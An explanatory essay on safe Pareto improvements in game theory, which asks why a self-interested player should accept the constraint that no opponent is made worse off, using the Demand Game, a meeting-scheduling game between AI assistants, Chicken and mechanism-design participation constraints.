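# Why safe Pareto improvements must not make the other player worse off

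## What is a safe Pareto improvement, and where does the other player come in?

In game theory, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how people play a game that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without the change, however the game would otherwise have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) defined the term in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

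Suppose A and B would go to war over some territory, though both would rather not fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which they instead accept a lottery that gives A the territory with the same probability that A would have won the war. Each side keeps its chance of getting the land, and both avoid the damage of fighting.

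A safe Pareto improvement must leave no player worse off, including the opponent. But game theorists usually assume that players care only about their own payoffs. Such a player has an obvious reason to refuse a change that might hurt her, though it is much less clear why she should refuse one that helps her and hurts someone else.

### Games and improvements

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. These payoffs are utilities, which measure how much a player wants each outcome, all things considered. A player who is unsure what will happen calculates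 her expected utility by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results.

A player gets more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 2 instead of 1 if the other defects). This means that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. So two sensible players both defect and get (2, 2), although they could have had (3, 3) by cooperating.

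Going from (2, 2) to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement, because no player gets less. Oesterheld and Conitzer count even an unchanged pair of payoffs as a Pareto improvement, and call the improvement strict if at least one player gets more. Going from (2, 2) to (4, 1) is not a Pareto improvement, because the second player loses 1, and no gain to the first player can make up for that.

Chicken is harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma because the players don't know which outcome they are improving on. Each of two players can Dare or Swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version with one more action, which is dominated and which we leave aside here. If one player dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 3 each, and if both dare they get −9 each. Both (Dare, Swerve)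 and (Swerve, Dare) are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player could gain by changing only her own action. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which she dares.

Suppose somebody proposes to toss a coin between the two equilibria. The toss is worth 3 to each player. This is an improvement for a player who expected a crash, but a player who expected the other to swerve would be giving up 5 for 3.

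Sauerberg and Oesterheld see three obstacles to such a deal. First, it may be unclear how the game would have gone without it. Second, the players may have clear beliefs that conflict. If each expects to get 5, for example, no deal can satisfy both. Third, even players whose beliefs would allow a deal have a reason to misreport them, since a player who claims that she was going to dare anyway can ask for more.

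### Leaving the game to a representative

Oesterheld and Conitzer build their paper around a story with the same difficulty. Between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, lies a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain from demanding it, and each can raise an army or not. That makes four actions: demand with the military (DM), refrain with the military (RM), demand by sending only the country's leader (DL), and refrain without any army (RL). These are the payoffs of the Demand Game, with Aliceland's first, for the cases in which both countries have an army or neither has:

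| | Both demand | Only Aliceland demands | Only Bobbesia demands | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Neither armed** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries send an army to claim the desert, they fight a devastating war and each gets −3. If only one country has an army, it invades the other, regardless of what either demanded. The invader then gets 5 and the other country gets −5.

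Each parliament appoints a commission to choose its action, one led by Alice and the other by Bob. An agent who plays the game on a player's behalf is that player's *representative*. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that Alice pursues whatever Aliceland instructs her to pursue, which sets aside the conflicts of interest that economists who study delegation mostly worry about. They also assume that she is a better strategist than her parliament. The obvious instruction is then to "make whatever demands you think are best for our country". The *default* is whatever happens if both parliaments give only that instruction. Both parliaments' instructions are public and binding.

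By default, both countries would arm, since each does better with an army whatever the other does. What they would do next is hard to predict. Alice may demand the desert while Bob yields, or the other way round, or both may hold back. They may also go to war, because even brilliant strategists can fail to settle on the same equilibrium.

The game is symmetric, so perhaps the parliaments should expect its one symmetric equilibrium, in which each armed country makes its demand with probability 1/4. The chance of war would then be 1/16, and each country's expected payoff would be 0.75. Two parliaments that believed this could just agree on (RM, RM), which is worth 1 to each. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise the possibility in a footnote but do not think it generalises. They chose a symmetric game only for simplicity, and in many games no equilibrium stands out.

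They give two more reasons for doubting that the players can put probabilities on default play. First, a parliament delegates because it cannot, or would rather not, work out how the game should go. Second, there is no generally accepted procedure for choosing among equilibria. In a later paper, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". A player who cannot or will not attach probabilities to the possibilities faces *Knightian uncertainty*, a term that goes back to the economist Frank Knight.

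### The definition and its three parts

Without probabilities a player cannot compare averages, but she can still recognise a change that comes out ahead in every case. Write Γ for the original game, Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives reach when they play it, and **u** for the list of the players' payoffs. Now suppose that the players send their representatives into a different game, Γˢ. It permits only some of the original actions, and it may attach different payoffs to them. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

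**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

On both sides, **u** stands for what the players themselves want, whatever they may have told their representatives to want. And because **u** is a list, the formula for two players contains two inequalities and a condition on both of them. Seen from Player 1's side, it comes apart like this:

- *Safe.* The inequalities hold with certainty, so they hold however the representatives would have played.
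- *For me.* u₁(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u₁(Π(Γ)). Player 1 gets at least what she would have got by default.
- *For you.* u₂(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u₂(Π(Γ)). Player 2 gets at least what he would have got by default. This is the *non-worsening constraint*.

Oesterheld and Conitzer justify their approach in another footnote. If Player 1 has several models of how the representatives might behave, but no probabilities over them, she should still prefer Γˢ when it gives her at least as much as Γ under every model and more under at least one. Decision theorists call this reasoning dominance, and it is widely accepted. It fully justifies "safe" and "for me", but it considers only Player 1's own payoffs. Player 2 can apply the same argument to his payoffs, which gives him a reason to insist on the non-worsening constraint but doesn't give Player 1 one.

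In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer define a *safe improvement* relative to whatever ordering of the outcomes one chooses, which may simply be one player's preferences. A safe Pareto improvement is the special case in which one outcome ranks above another only if it is no worse for any player. So a player could use the same framework to look for changes that are safe for herself, and ignore her opponent.

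### A clash without armies

For the Demand Game, Oesterheld and Conitzer propose the following. The parliaments forbid Alice and Bob to raise an army, which leaves DL and RL. They also tell them to treat a clash of demands, (DL, DL), as if it were a war. Its true value to each country is 1, but the representatives must count it as −3. They therefore play this game:

| Alice \ Bob | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
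| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. Without this condition, Aliceland could send its army against a country that had just committed not to use its own, and get a payoff of 5. Game theorists study such conditional instructions as program games.

The representatives treat a harmless clash as a war because going by the true payoffs could leave one country worse off. With the true payoffs, demanding would give a higher payoff than refraining whatever the other did (1 against 0, or 2 against 1). Both would demand every time, and each country would get 1. That is much better than war, but if Alice would otherwise have demanded the desert and Bob would have yielded, Aliceland loses 1 by the change. The pretence prevents this loss because it leaves each representative with the same reasons to yield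 or stand firm as before.

Proving that the new game is an SPI requires two assumptions about the representatives. The *elimination* assumption is that they never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action does not affect how they play the remaining game. The *isomorphism* assumption is that they play isomorphic games in the same way once the strictly dominated actions are removed. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant) turns the first game into the second.

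The proof begins with elimination. Both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, so Alice and Bob play the Demand Game as if it contained only DM and RM. This reduced two-by-two game has the same payoffs as the new game, and only the names of the actions differ. By isomorphism, Alice demands without an army in exactly the cases where she would have demanded with one, and the same is true of Bob. We can therefore compare each default outcome with its counterpart in the new game.

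The next table does this, with true payoffs throughout. For comparison, it includes the version without the pretence and a change that Aliceland might like better, in which Alice always demands with an army and Bob always yields.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | No armies, clash counts as war | No armies, true payoffs | Alice demands, Bob yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand (war) | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
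| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer's proposal changes only one outcome. War becomes a harmless quarrel, which raises both countries' payoffs from −3 to 1. The improvement is strict if war had any chance of happening. Disarming with true payoffs is not safe, because one country or the other loses whenever only one of them would have demanded.

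The change in the last column is safe for Aliceland, which never gets less than it would under the default and gets more than it would under the SPI in three rows out of four. But it doesn't qualify as an SPI, because Bobbesia gets 0 in two rows where the default would have given it 2 or 1. Without the non-worsening constraint in the definition, a selfish Aliceland that could bring about either this change or the SPI would choose this one.

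How safe the change is depends on the two assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer call them fairly weak, and they show informally that representatives could satisfy both at once. For example, each representative could own a book with one page for every type of game that has no dominated actions. It would strike out the dominated actions, look up the page for the remaining game, and take the action listed there. Elimination is a common assumption in game theory, though it becomes implausible if the representatives can make binding commitments of their own or if they play the same game repeatedly. Isomorphism is easier to doubt. People often coordinate on a salient outcome, called a focal point, and what is salient can depend on the names of the actions. Perhaps Alice would yield to an army but not to an ambassador, even if the payoffs were the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if such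 context matters, it belongs in the description of the game, and two games that differ in it no longer count as the same. This preserves the assumption but makes it apply to fewer real cases.

The harmless clash builds on an earlier idea, the *surrogate goal*. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a web page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he then worked. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a 2017 post that appeared on the Center's blog in 2018, Baumann imagined an agent who makes herself care about preventing a platinum sphere of an exact size, in the hope that extortionists will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening her life.

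### The Scheduling Game

The Scheduling Game of DiGiovanni and colleagues is a smaller example, useful for calculations. Two people each have an AI assistant choose a time for a meeting. There are three slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same one.

| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
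| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots (a mismatch) | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 likes slot 1 best and Player 2 likes slot 2 best. Both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet at all. But each assistant may hold out for its own principal's favourite, and then the meeting would never happen.

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that whenever the assistants would have ended up with different slots, they both go to slot 3 instead. This remedy does not fit the definition above, in which the players choose a new game for their representatives, because nobody has to tell the assistants to value anything differently. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore define an SPI more generally, as any rule that turns each possible way of playing into another, such that no player ever does worse and at least one player sometimes does better. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni shows how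 the older definition fits this one if the unknown "way of playing" is how the representatives will handle whatever game they face. Both definitions require that no player be made worse off.

These players, unlike the two parliaments, may have probabilities. DiGiovanni and colleagues put no numbers on their example, so suppose for the sake of the arithmetic that both players hold this belief about the default: the assistants agree on slot 1 with probability 0.4, they agree on slot 2 with probability 0.4, and they fail to agree with probability 0.2. By default Player 1 then expects

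0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6,

and Player 2, whose 3 and 1 come in the opposite order, expects 1.6 as well. If slot 3 replaces every mismatch, the last term becomes 0.2 × 1 and each of them expects 1.8.

The calculation assumes that knowing slot 3 is the fallback does not make either assistant bargain harder. Under that assumption, the direction of the change does not depend on the probabilities. A mismatch gives the players (0, 0) and slot 3 gives them (1, 1), so both gain if there would have been a mismatch, and nothing changes otherwise.

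Player 1's extra 0.2 comes entirely from her own payoff at slot 3. Suppose slot 3 still gave her a payoff of 1 but gave Player 2 −1, perhaps because he would have to get up at four in the morning. Her sum would still be 1.8, so she would have just as much reason to want the change, but it would no longer be an SPI.

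## Why should an expected-utility maximiser care whether the other player loses?

If Player 1 gains the same 0.2 whether or not Player 2 has to get up at four in the morning, it is hard to see why she should accept a rule that protects his sleep. An expected-utility maximiser compares options only by her own expected utility, so the same difficulty arises in any example where his loss doesn't change her gain.

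Let X be the set of all instructions that Player 1 could give her representative, and write V(x) for the payoff that she expects from instruction x, given her beliefs. An expected-utility maximiser chooses an instruction with the highest V(x). Now let C be the part of X that contains only the instructions that never leave Player 2 worse off than the default. Everything in C is also in X, so

max V(x) over C ≤ max V(x) over X.

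The non-worsening constraint can therefore never raise Player 1's expected payoff. If one of her best instructions lies in C, the constraint leaves that payoff unchanged, but she could have found that instruction by maximising alone. Otherwise, the constraint lowers her expected payoff.

A maximiser can therefore justify the constraint only by working out her best instruction and finding that it leaves Player 2 no worse off.

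### What the constraint costs in the Scheduling Game

Take the same belief about the default as before: slot 1 and slot 2 have a probability of 0.4 each, and a mismatch has 0.2. Suppose also that nothing resists Player 1. If she publicly binds her assistant to slot 1, Player 2's assistant sees this and goes there too, because a meeting in slot 1 is worth 1 to Player 2 and no meeting is worth 0. Here are four things she might do, with the payoffs that would replace each default outcome:

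| What Player 1 does | Default is slot 1 | Default is slot 2 | Default is a mismatch | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binds herself to slot 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Turns each mismatch into slot 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Turns each mismatch into slot 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Leaves the default alone | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

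The 2.2 comes from 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3. Both ways of repairing a mismatch are SPIs. Player 2 gets 1 from either repair, so only Player 1 has a preference between them.

No SPI can give Player 1 more than 2.2. When the default is slot 2, Player 2 gets 3, and no other outcome of the game gives him that much, so an SPI can't change the outcome. When the default is slot 1, Player 1 already has her favourite outcome. An SPI can therefore raise her payoff only in the mismatches, where she can get at most 3 each time.

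So the constraint lowers her expected utility by 3 − 2.2 = 0.8. This loss comes entirely from the cases in which the assistants would have agreed on slot 2. Those cases have a probability of 0.4, and binding herself to slot 1 would gain her 2 in each. In general the loss is 2q, where q is the probability she gives to slot 2. If q were 1%, she would lose only 0.02 and might not mind. But the loss is zero only if she is certain that the assistants would not have settled on slot 2.

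Binding herself to slot 1 is also "safe" for her. She gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, so she cannot do worse than the default, however the assistants would have behaved. Player 2 gains 1 if the assistants would have chosen different slots and loses 2 if they would have met in slot 2.

One objection is that Player 2 can reason in the same way, which would leave both players worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe such a case, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Player 1 thinks Player 2 will probably submit a program that chooses slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. Player 1 therefore submits "always slot 1", the best response to that program. Player 2 has the corresponding belief about Player 1 and submits "always slot 2". They end up in different slots, and both get 0.

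This is a good reason for Player 1 to think harder about whether Player 2 will give way. If she has overestimated the chance that he will, her V is wrong and she should correct it. But she could have predicted his behaviour correctly without giving any weight to his payoff. Her restraint would not have made him more restrained either, since the players submit their programs at the same time.

### Does uncertainty explain it?

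Perhaps the constraint makes sense for players who can't assign probabilities to outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced SPIs for players under this kind of uncertainty, called Knightian uncertainty, and they require that an attempted improvement on the default "incurs no regret in the worst-case". A parliament that has no idea how likely war is can reasonably ask for such a guarantee.

If the guarantee only has to cover Player 1, she can compare her options by her own payoffs in the three cases, without using probabilities. The default gives her 3, 1 and 0. With slot 3 as the fallback she gets 3, 1 and 1, and with slot 1 as the fallback she gets 3, 1 and 3. Binding herself to slot 1 gives her 3, 3 and 3. She can rank binding first because it is at least as good as each of the other options in every case and better in at least one.

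If anything, Knightian uncertainty makes the puzzle worse. A player who can assign probabilities might find slot 2 so unlikely that the constraint barely lowers her expected utility. A player who can't assign them can't draw that conclusion, and simple dominance already favours slot 1. Her regret relative to the default is zero in every case. Player 2 may regret the change by as much as 2, but she doesn't yet have a reason to count his regret.

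The obstacles to a deal that Sauerberg and Oesterheld list (an unclear default, conflicting beliefs and an incentive to misreport them) also don't explain why Player 1 should care whether Player 2 loses. Player 2's expectation that he would dare and win matters a great deal if both players must sign, but Player 1 doesn't need to ask about it if she can act alone.

### Improvements that are safe for one player only

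In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer separate the method from the question of whom it should benefit. They imagine a principal who chooses which of several games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow. The principal may be a friend of both or of only one, or may have preferences of her own, like a seller who designs an auction to make a profit.

The maximiser starts with assumptions about how the two games' outcomes are related, such as the isomorphism assumption. She then considers every combination of outcomes that fits these assumptions and checks whether one game's outcome always ranks at least as high as the other's in her own ordering.

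The principal uses the ordering only at the last step. Before that, she reasons about behaviour, without considering who ought to gain. If she knows how outcomes of game A correspond to outcomes of game B, and how those of B correspond to those of game C, she can link the outcomes of A to those of C.

Chicken is a good test case. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. Swerving is always better for Player 2 than conceding, so by default he never concedes.

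In their improvement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips at the same time. They have committed in advance to specific actions for each combination of slips. If Player 1 has written "dare" and Player 2 "swerve", for example, Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays him 3 out of her 8, which leaves them with 5 and 3. The commitments turn every payoff v of the original game into 0.5v + 2.5. The game on paper is therefore isomorphic to the original game with the action of conceding removed, so the players should write down whatever they would otherwise have done.

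In a cruder scheme, the players play Chicken as before, but Player 2 has to pay Player 1 a fee of 1 whatever happens.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | The game on paper | Chicken with a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −8, −10 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | 6, 0 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 2 |

Adding a constant to one player's payoffs and subtracting it from the other's gives an isomorphic game. By the same assumptions as before, the players dare and swerve exactly when they would have without the fee, so Player 1 gains 1 and Player 2 loses 1 in every outcome. The fee is therefore a safe improvement for Player 1, but it is not an SPI because it makes Player 2 worse off. Player 2 is unlikely to sign such a contract, but that prediction does not follow from the elimination and isomorphism assumptions,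 which would support a fee of 100 just as well.

The constraint also doesn't make safe improvements easier to find, at least in the worst case. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that recognising a safe improvement is in general co-NP-complete, whether the principal goes by Player 1's preferences or by the Pareto ordering. No known method for co-NP-complete problems is always fast. They also find a fast method for a large class of natural assumptions, including elimination and isomorphism, and it works for any ordering.

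They also mention a case where the Pareto ordering would be the natural one to use. A group of people with different preferences may have a definite group preference only where its members agree. If Aliceland and Bobbesia choose together, they can say as a group that a quarrel is better than a war, but not who should get the desert. Player 1, by contrast, chooses for herself. Her preferences rank any two outcomes, so she would discard information if she ignored every comparison on which Player 2 disagreed.

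### Better than the default, but is it best?

The problem with the other player's payoff is part of a wider gap in the argument for SPIs. A proof that a change is an SPI compares it only with the default, but Player 1 can choose anything in X. An instruction may beat the default in every case and still be worse than some other instruction.

This problem also arises for unselfish players, such as someone who wants to maximise the sum of the two payoffs in the Scheduling Game. Making slot 3 the fallback raises the expected total from the default of 3.2 to 3.6, but making slot 1 the fallback, or binding Player 1 to slot 1, raises it to 4. That person should therefore also reject slot 3, even though making it the fallback is an SPI.

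Oesterheld's essay *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* discusses this problem. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, restates it in terms of programs, the conditional commitments that determine what each player does. Let P be the space of original programs. In the Demand Game, these are all the ways in which Alice and Bob might play if their parliaments left the game to them. An SPI turns each p in P into some f(p) that is at least as good for everybody. This compares f(p) only with the original p, not with programs outside P. For example, a parliament could take the decision away from its representative and order its army into the desert. The proof that the SPI improves on every p does not cover that option.

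Oesterheld and Conitzer do offer a result about such deviations. Suppose Bobbesia submits a program that plays the SPI if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Aliceland can then do no better than submit the same program. If it submitted anything else, Bobbesia would send its army into the desert, and Aliceland could get at most 0, by arming and yielding. Under the SPI it never gets less than 0. The two programs therefore form a Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI has such an equilibrium, provided that each player's default payoff is no lower than her minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can.

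However, the SPI is not the only stable arrangement. In another equilibrium, Alice always demands with an army and Bob always arms and yields. Alice gets 2, the most she can get against an armed opponent, and Bob gets 0, which is better than the −3 he would get from a war. The non-worsening constraint rules out this arrangement. Aliceland should go along with the SPI if it expects Bobbesia to submit the conditional program, but should send the army if it expects Bobbesia to yield. The theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

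DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap by finding a transformation that is an SPI on any space of programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this with *renegotiation programs*, each of which contains an ordinary program as its default. If the other player also uses a renegotiation program, the program computes what the two defaults would do together. It then replaces a bad result with a better one if both programs name the same replacement. Any program can serve as the default, so every program has an improved version.

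That includes "always slot 1". Player 1 can submit a program that chooses slot 1 by default but accepts slot 3 if the assistants would otherwise choose different slots. If Player 2's default is also slot 1, she gets 3 as before. If his default is slot 2 and his program accepts slot 3 on the same condition, they both get 1 instead of 0. Insisting on slot 1 is now less risky for her, and she still has no reason to stop.

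Player 2's guarantee has also changed. The renegotiated outcome is at least as good for him as the outcome of the two submitted defaults, but one of those defaults may already be a demand for slot 1. He may therefore do worse than if Player 1 had left her assistant to negotiate freely. So even if this approach closes Oesterheld's gap, it does not explain why Player 1 should respect the original default.

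### Sympathy, fairness and self-interest

Strictly speaking, sympathy for Player 2 can't give Player 1 a reason beyond her payoffs, because her utilities already cover everything she wants. Any sympathy should therefore be in her numbers. If it isn't, we should correct them and ask the question again about the new game.

Suppose that the payoffs in the table stand only for what each player personally gets from the meeting, on a common scale, and that Player 1 adds w times Player 2's payoff to her own. Binding herself to slot 1 is then worth 3 + w to her, and the SPI with slot 1 as the fallback is worth 2.2 + 1.8w. She prefers the SPI only if w is greater than 1, which means she would have to care about Player 2 more than about herself. For the SPI with slot 3 as the fallback, w would have to be greater than 1.5.

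Ordinary sympathy is too weak to justify the non-worsening constraint because it allows one person's gain to make up for another's loss. When the default is slot 2, her lock-in takes 2 from him and gives 2 to her. The constraint would forbid her to take 2 from him even if she gained 200.

A moral rule could be as strict as this constraint. Many people think it wrong to enrich yourself at someone else's expense, even when the benefits outweigh the harms. A player who accepts this rule has a reason to respect the constraint, but she no longer always picks the instruction with the highest V, so she is not the player the puzzle is about.

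Fairness is an awkward basis for this constraint. The constraint protects what Player 2 would have got by default, even if he would have got it by bullying. It also permits the SPI that turns every mismatch into (3, 1), which someone with a strong sense of fairness might reject. DiGiovanni sees it as an advantage of SPIs that the players don't need to agree on what a fair deal is. But if fairness were the reason for protecting the other player, they might have to argue about it.

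The remaining possibility is that Player 2's loss affects what he does, and that what he does affects Player 1. So far V has taken his reaction for granted. The 3 for binding herself to slot 1 depends on his assistant's turning up there. If he would sooner cancel the meeting than let her dictate the time, the same instruction is worth 0. Write r(x) for his response to her instruction x. Her expected payoff is then

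V(x) = E[u₁(x, r(x))].

Only her own payoff, u₁, appears in this formula. His payoff matters to her because r may depend on it. He may refuse to sign a contract that makes him worse off, or retaliate against a commitment he had no say in. Only this one of the three answers keeps her selfish. It also meets the requirement that a maximiser derive the constraint rather than assume it, because if he responds badly enough to every instruction outside C, her best instruction lies inside C.

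But this reason applies only if Player 2 can find out what she has done and is able and willing to act against it. If she needs his signature, he can protect himself without losing anything by withholding it. If she doesn't, staying away from slot 1 means giving up the payoff of 1 he would have got there. A Player 2 who always makes the best of whatever she has fixed will not give that up, so she still gets 3 against him by binding herself to slot 1.

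## Is this the same as the participation constraint in mechanism design?

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory about choosing the rules of an auction, a contract or a vote. Even a designer who wants only money has to choose rules that leave no participant worse off than if they had stayed out. This is the *participation constraint*, which many economists call individual rationality.

The participation constraint, which few people find puzzling, looks a lot like the non-worsening constraint. If the two are the same, there is a standard explanation for why Player 1 should protect Player 2.

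### A seller and a buyer who can leave

Suppose a seller owns an item that is worthless to her. There is one possible buyer, who values it at 10 or 6 with equal probability, and only he knows which. She names a price, and he accepts or rejects it.

At a price of 10, the buyer buys half the time, so the seller earns 5 on average. At a price of 6, he always buys, so she earns 6. A price in between would lose the low-value buyer and get less than possible from the high-value one (a price of 7 would earn 3.5). Shah's *Mechanism Design w/ Money* gives the general rule for a single buyer, which is to maximise the price times the probability of a sale. So the seller charges 6, and the high-value buyer gains 4 while the low-value buyer gains nothing.

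She doesn't care about either of them. If she could see how much the buyer valued the good, she would charge him 10 or 6 accordingly and keep the 4 for herself. If she could force him to buy, she would charge far more, and she stops at 6 only because he can leave.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, solves this problem for any number of bidders. His seller maximises her expected utility under three kinds of constraint: she has only one object to allocate, no bidder may gain by lying about his value, and each bidder's expected utility must be at least zero, whatever his value. Myerson imposes the last constraint because the seller "cannot force a bidder to participate", and a bidder who stays away neither gets the object nor pays anything.

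The bidders' utilities therefore appear in the constraints but not in the seller's objective. *Introduction to Mechanism Design* (2014), a set of lecture slides, also separates the constraints from the objective. The designer may want to maximise welfare or revenue, and in either case she has to get people to take part.

The participation constraint can hinder even a designer who wants everyone to do well. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an object. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that if the ranges of their possible values overlap, no rules can achieve this while letting either trader refuse to take part, making honesty in both traders' interest, and using no outside money.

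For example, suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Efficient trade would require a subsidy of at least 1/6. Without one, the best rules allow a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which loses about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier mechanism, by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that achieves efficient trade without a subsidy, but some traders may expect to lose under it. A benevolent designer might accept those losses for the sake of the larger total, but those traders would refuse to participate.

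The participation constraint is therefore a fact about what people can do, and it applies to selfish and generous designers alike. For Player 1 to have the same reason not to make Player 2 worse off, there must be a similar fact about what Player 2 can do.

### Three versions of the constraint

How strict the participation constraint is depends on what a person knows when he can still leave. Let v be everyone's private information, v₂ his own part of it, and g(v) his gain from taking part rather than staying out.

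- *Ex ante:* E[g(v)] ≥ 0. He decides before he knows anything, so he has to gain or break even on average.
- *Interim:* E[g(v) | v₂] ≥ 0 for every v₂. He knows his own value but not the others'.
- *Ex post:* g(v) ≥ 0 for every v. He never loses by taking part, whatever everyone's values turn out to be.

The ex post version is the strictest. Someone who never loses in any case cannot lose on average either.

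Employment contracts often have ex ante timing. Rasmusen's (2006) slides *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge*, which accompany his textbook *Games and Information*, include a model in which a worker accepts or rejects a wage contract before chance decides whether conditions will be good or bad, so he has to judge the contract by its average payoff across the two.

The seller in the first example would benefit from this timing. If the buyer had to decide before he knew his value, she could offer him a binding contract to buy the good for 8. He would expect to break even, so he would be willing to sign it. She would earn 8 instead of 6, and he would lose 2 whenever the good turned out to be worth only 6 to him. A buyer who already knows that his value is 6 would refuse, so under the interim constraint she can charge only 6.

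Myerson and Satterthwaite use the interim version, and they point out that they do not require the ex post one. A strange auction near the end of Myerson's paper shows how far apart the two can be. There are two bidders, each with a value of 10 or 100, and their values tend to go together. A bidder with a value of 10 thinks that the other's value is 10 with probability 2/3 and 100 with probability 1/3. These are the rules:

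- If both values are 100, the seller picks a bidder at random and sells him the object for 100.
- If only one value is 100, she sells to that bidder for 100. She also charges the low bidder 30 and gives him nothing.
- If both values are 10, she gives one bidder 15 in cash and the other 5 in cash plus the object.

A low bidder expects 1/3 × (−30) + 2/3 × 15 = 0, so he is willing to take part. The seller earns 70 on average, which is all the object is worth to the bidders. The charge of 30 deters high bidders from claiming a value of 10, because a high bidder who did so would probably face another high bidder and have to pay it.

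This auction satisfies the interim constraint but not the ex post one, because a low bidder who faces a high bidder pays 30 and gets nothing. If the seller had to make sure that no bidder ever lost money, the most she could earn on average would be 66⅔, by keeping the object when both values are 10 and selling it for 100 otherwise. Myerson derives the same auction from a different restriction, that the seller never pays the bidders.

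So the ex post constraint costs this seller 3⅓, but it isn't always costly. *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade* proves that, for trade under private information, the rules can generally ensure that no trader ever makes a loss, without reducing efficiency any further.

### Default play as the outside option

The non-worsening constraint has the form of an ex post participation constraint. The outside option is default play, and the unknown is how the representatives would have behaved under it. An SPI protects Player 1 in the same way, but she doesn't need this protection because, as a designer, she can always keep the default.

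In the Scheduling Game, the ex ante version would allow Player 1 to take more. Suppose the players have the same beliefs about the default as before, and Player 1 proposes a lottery, which sends both assistants to slot 1 with probability 0.7 and to slot 2 with probability 0.3. Player 2 expects

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6,

exactly what he expects by default. Player 1 expects 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4, while the best SPI gives her 2.2. The lottery satisfies the ex ante constraint but it isn't an SPI. If the assistants would have met in slot 2, it gives Player 2 a 70% chance of losing 2.

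The interim version would lie in between if Player 2 knew something that Player 1 didn't, such as how stubborn his own assistant was. A lottery that suited him on average might then be unacceptable given what he knew.

The two constraints therefore have the same form, with default play replacing staying out. But sellers respect the participation constraint because buyers can walk away, and it is not yet clear whether Player 2 can do anything similar.

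### An opponent who cannot walk away

A buyer who leaves the shop gets a payoff of zero, whatever the seller does afterwards. Bobbesia can't leave in this sense. If it rejects Aliceland's proposal, Aliceland is still next door and can still affect its payoff.

Player 2 can at least refuse to meet, but that gives him 0, less than he gets from a meeting in any of the three slots and much less than the 1.6 he expects by default. If refusing were his outside option, the participation constraint would guarantee him only 0. The default is worth more to him because it includes meetings, which he can't have without Player 1.

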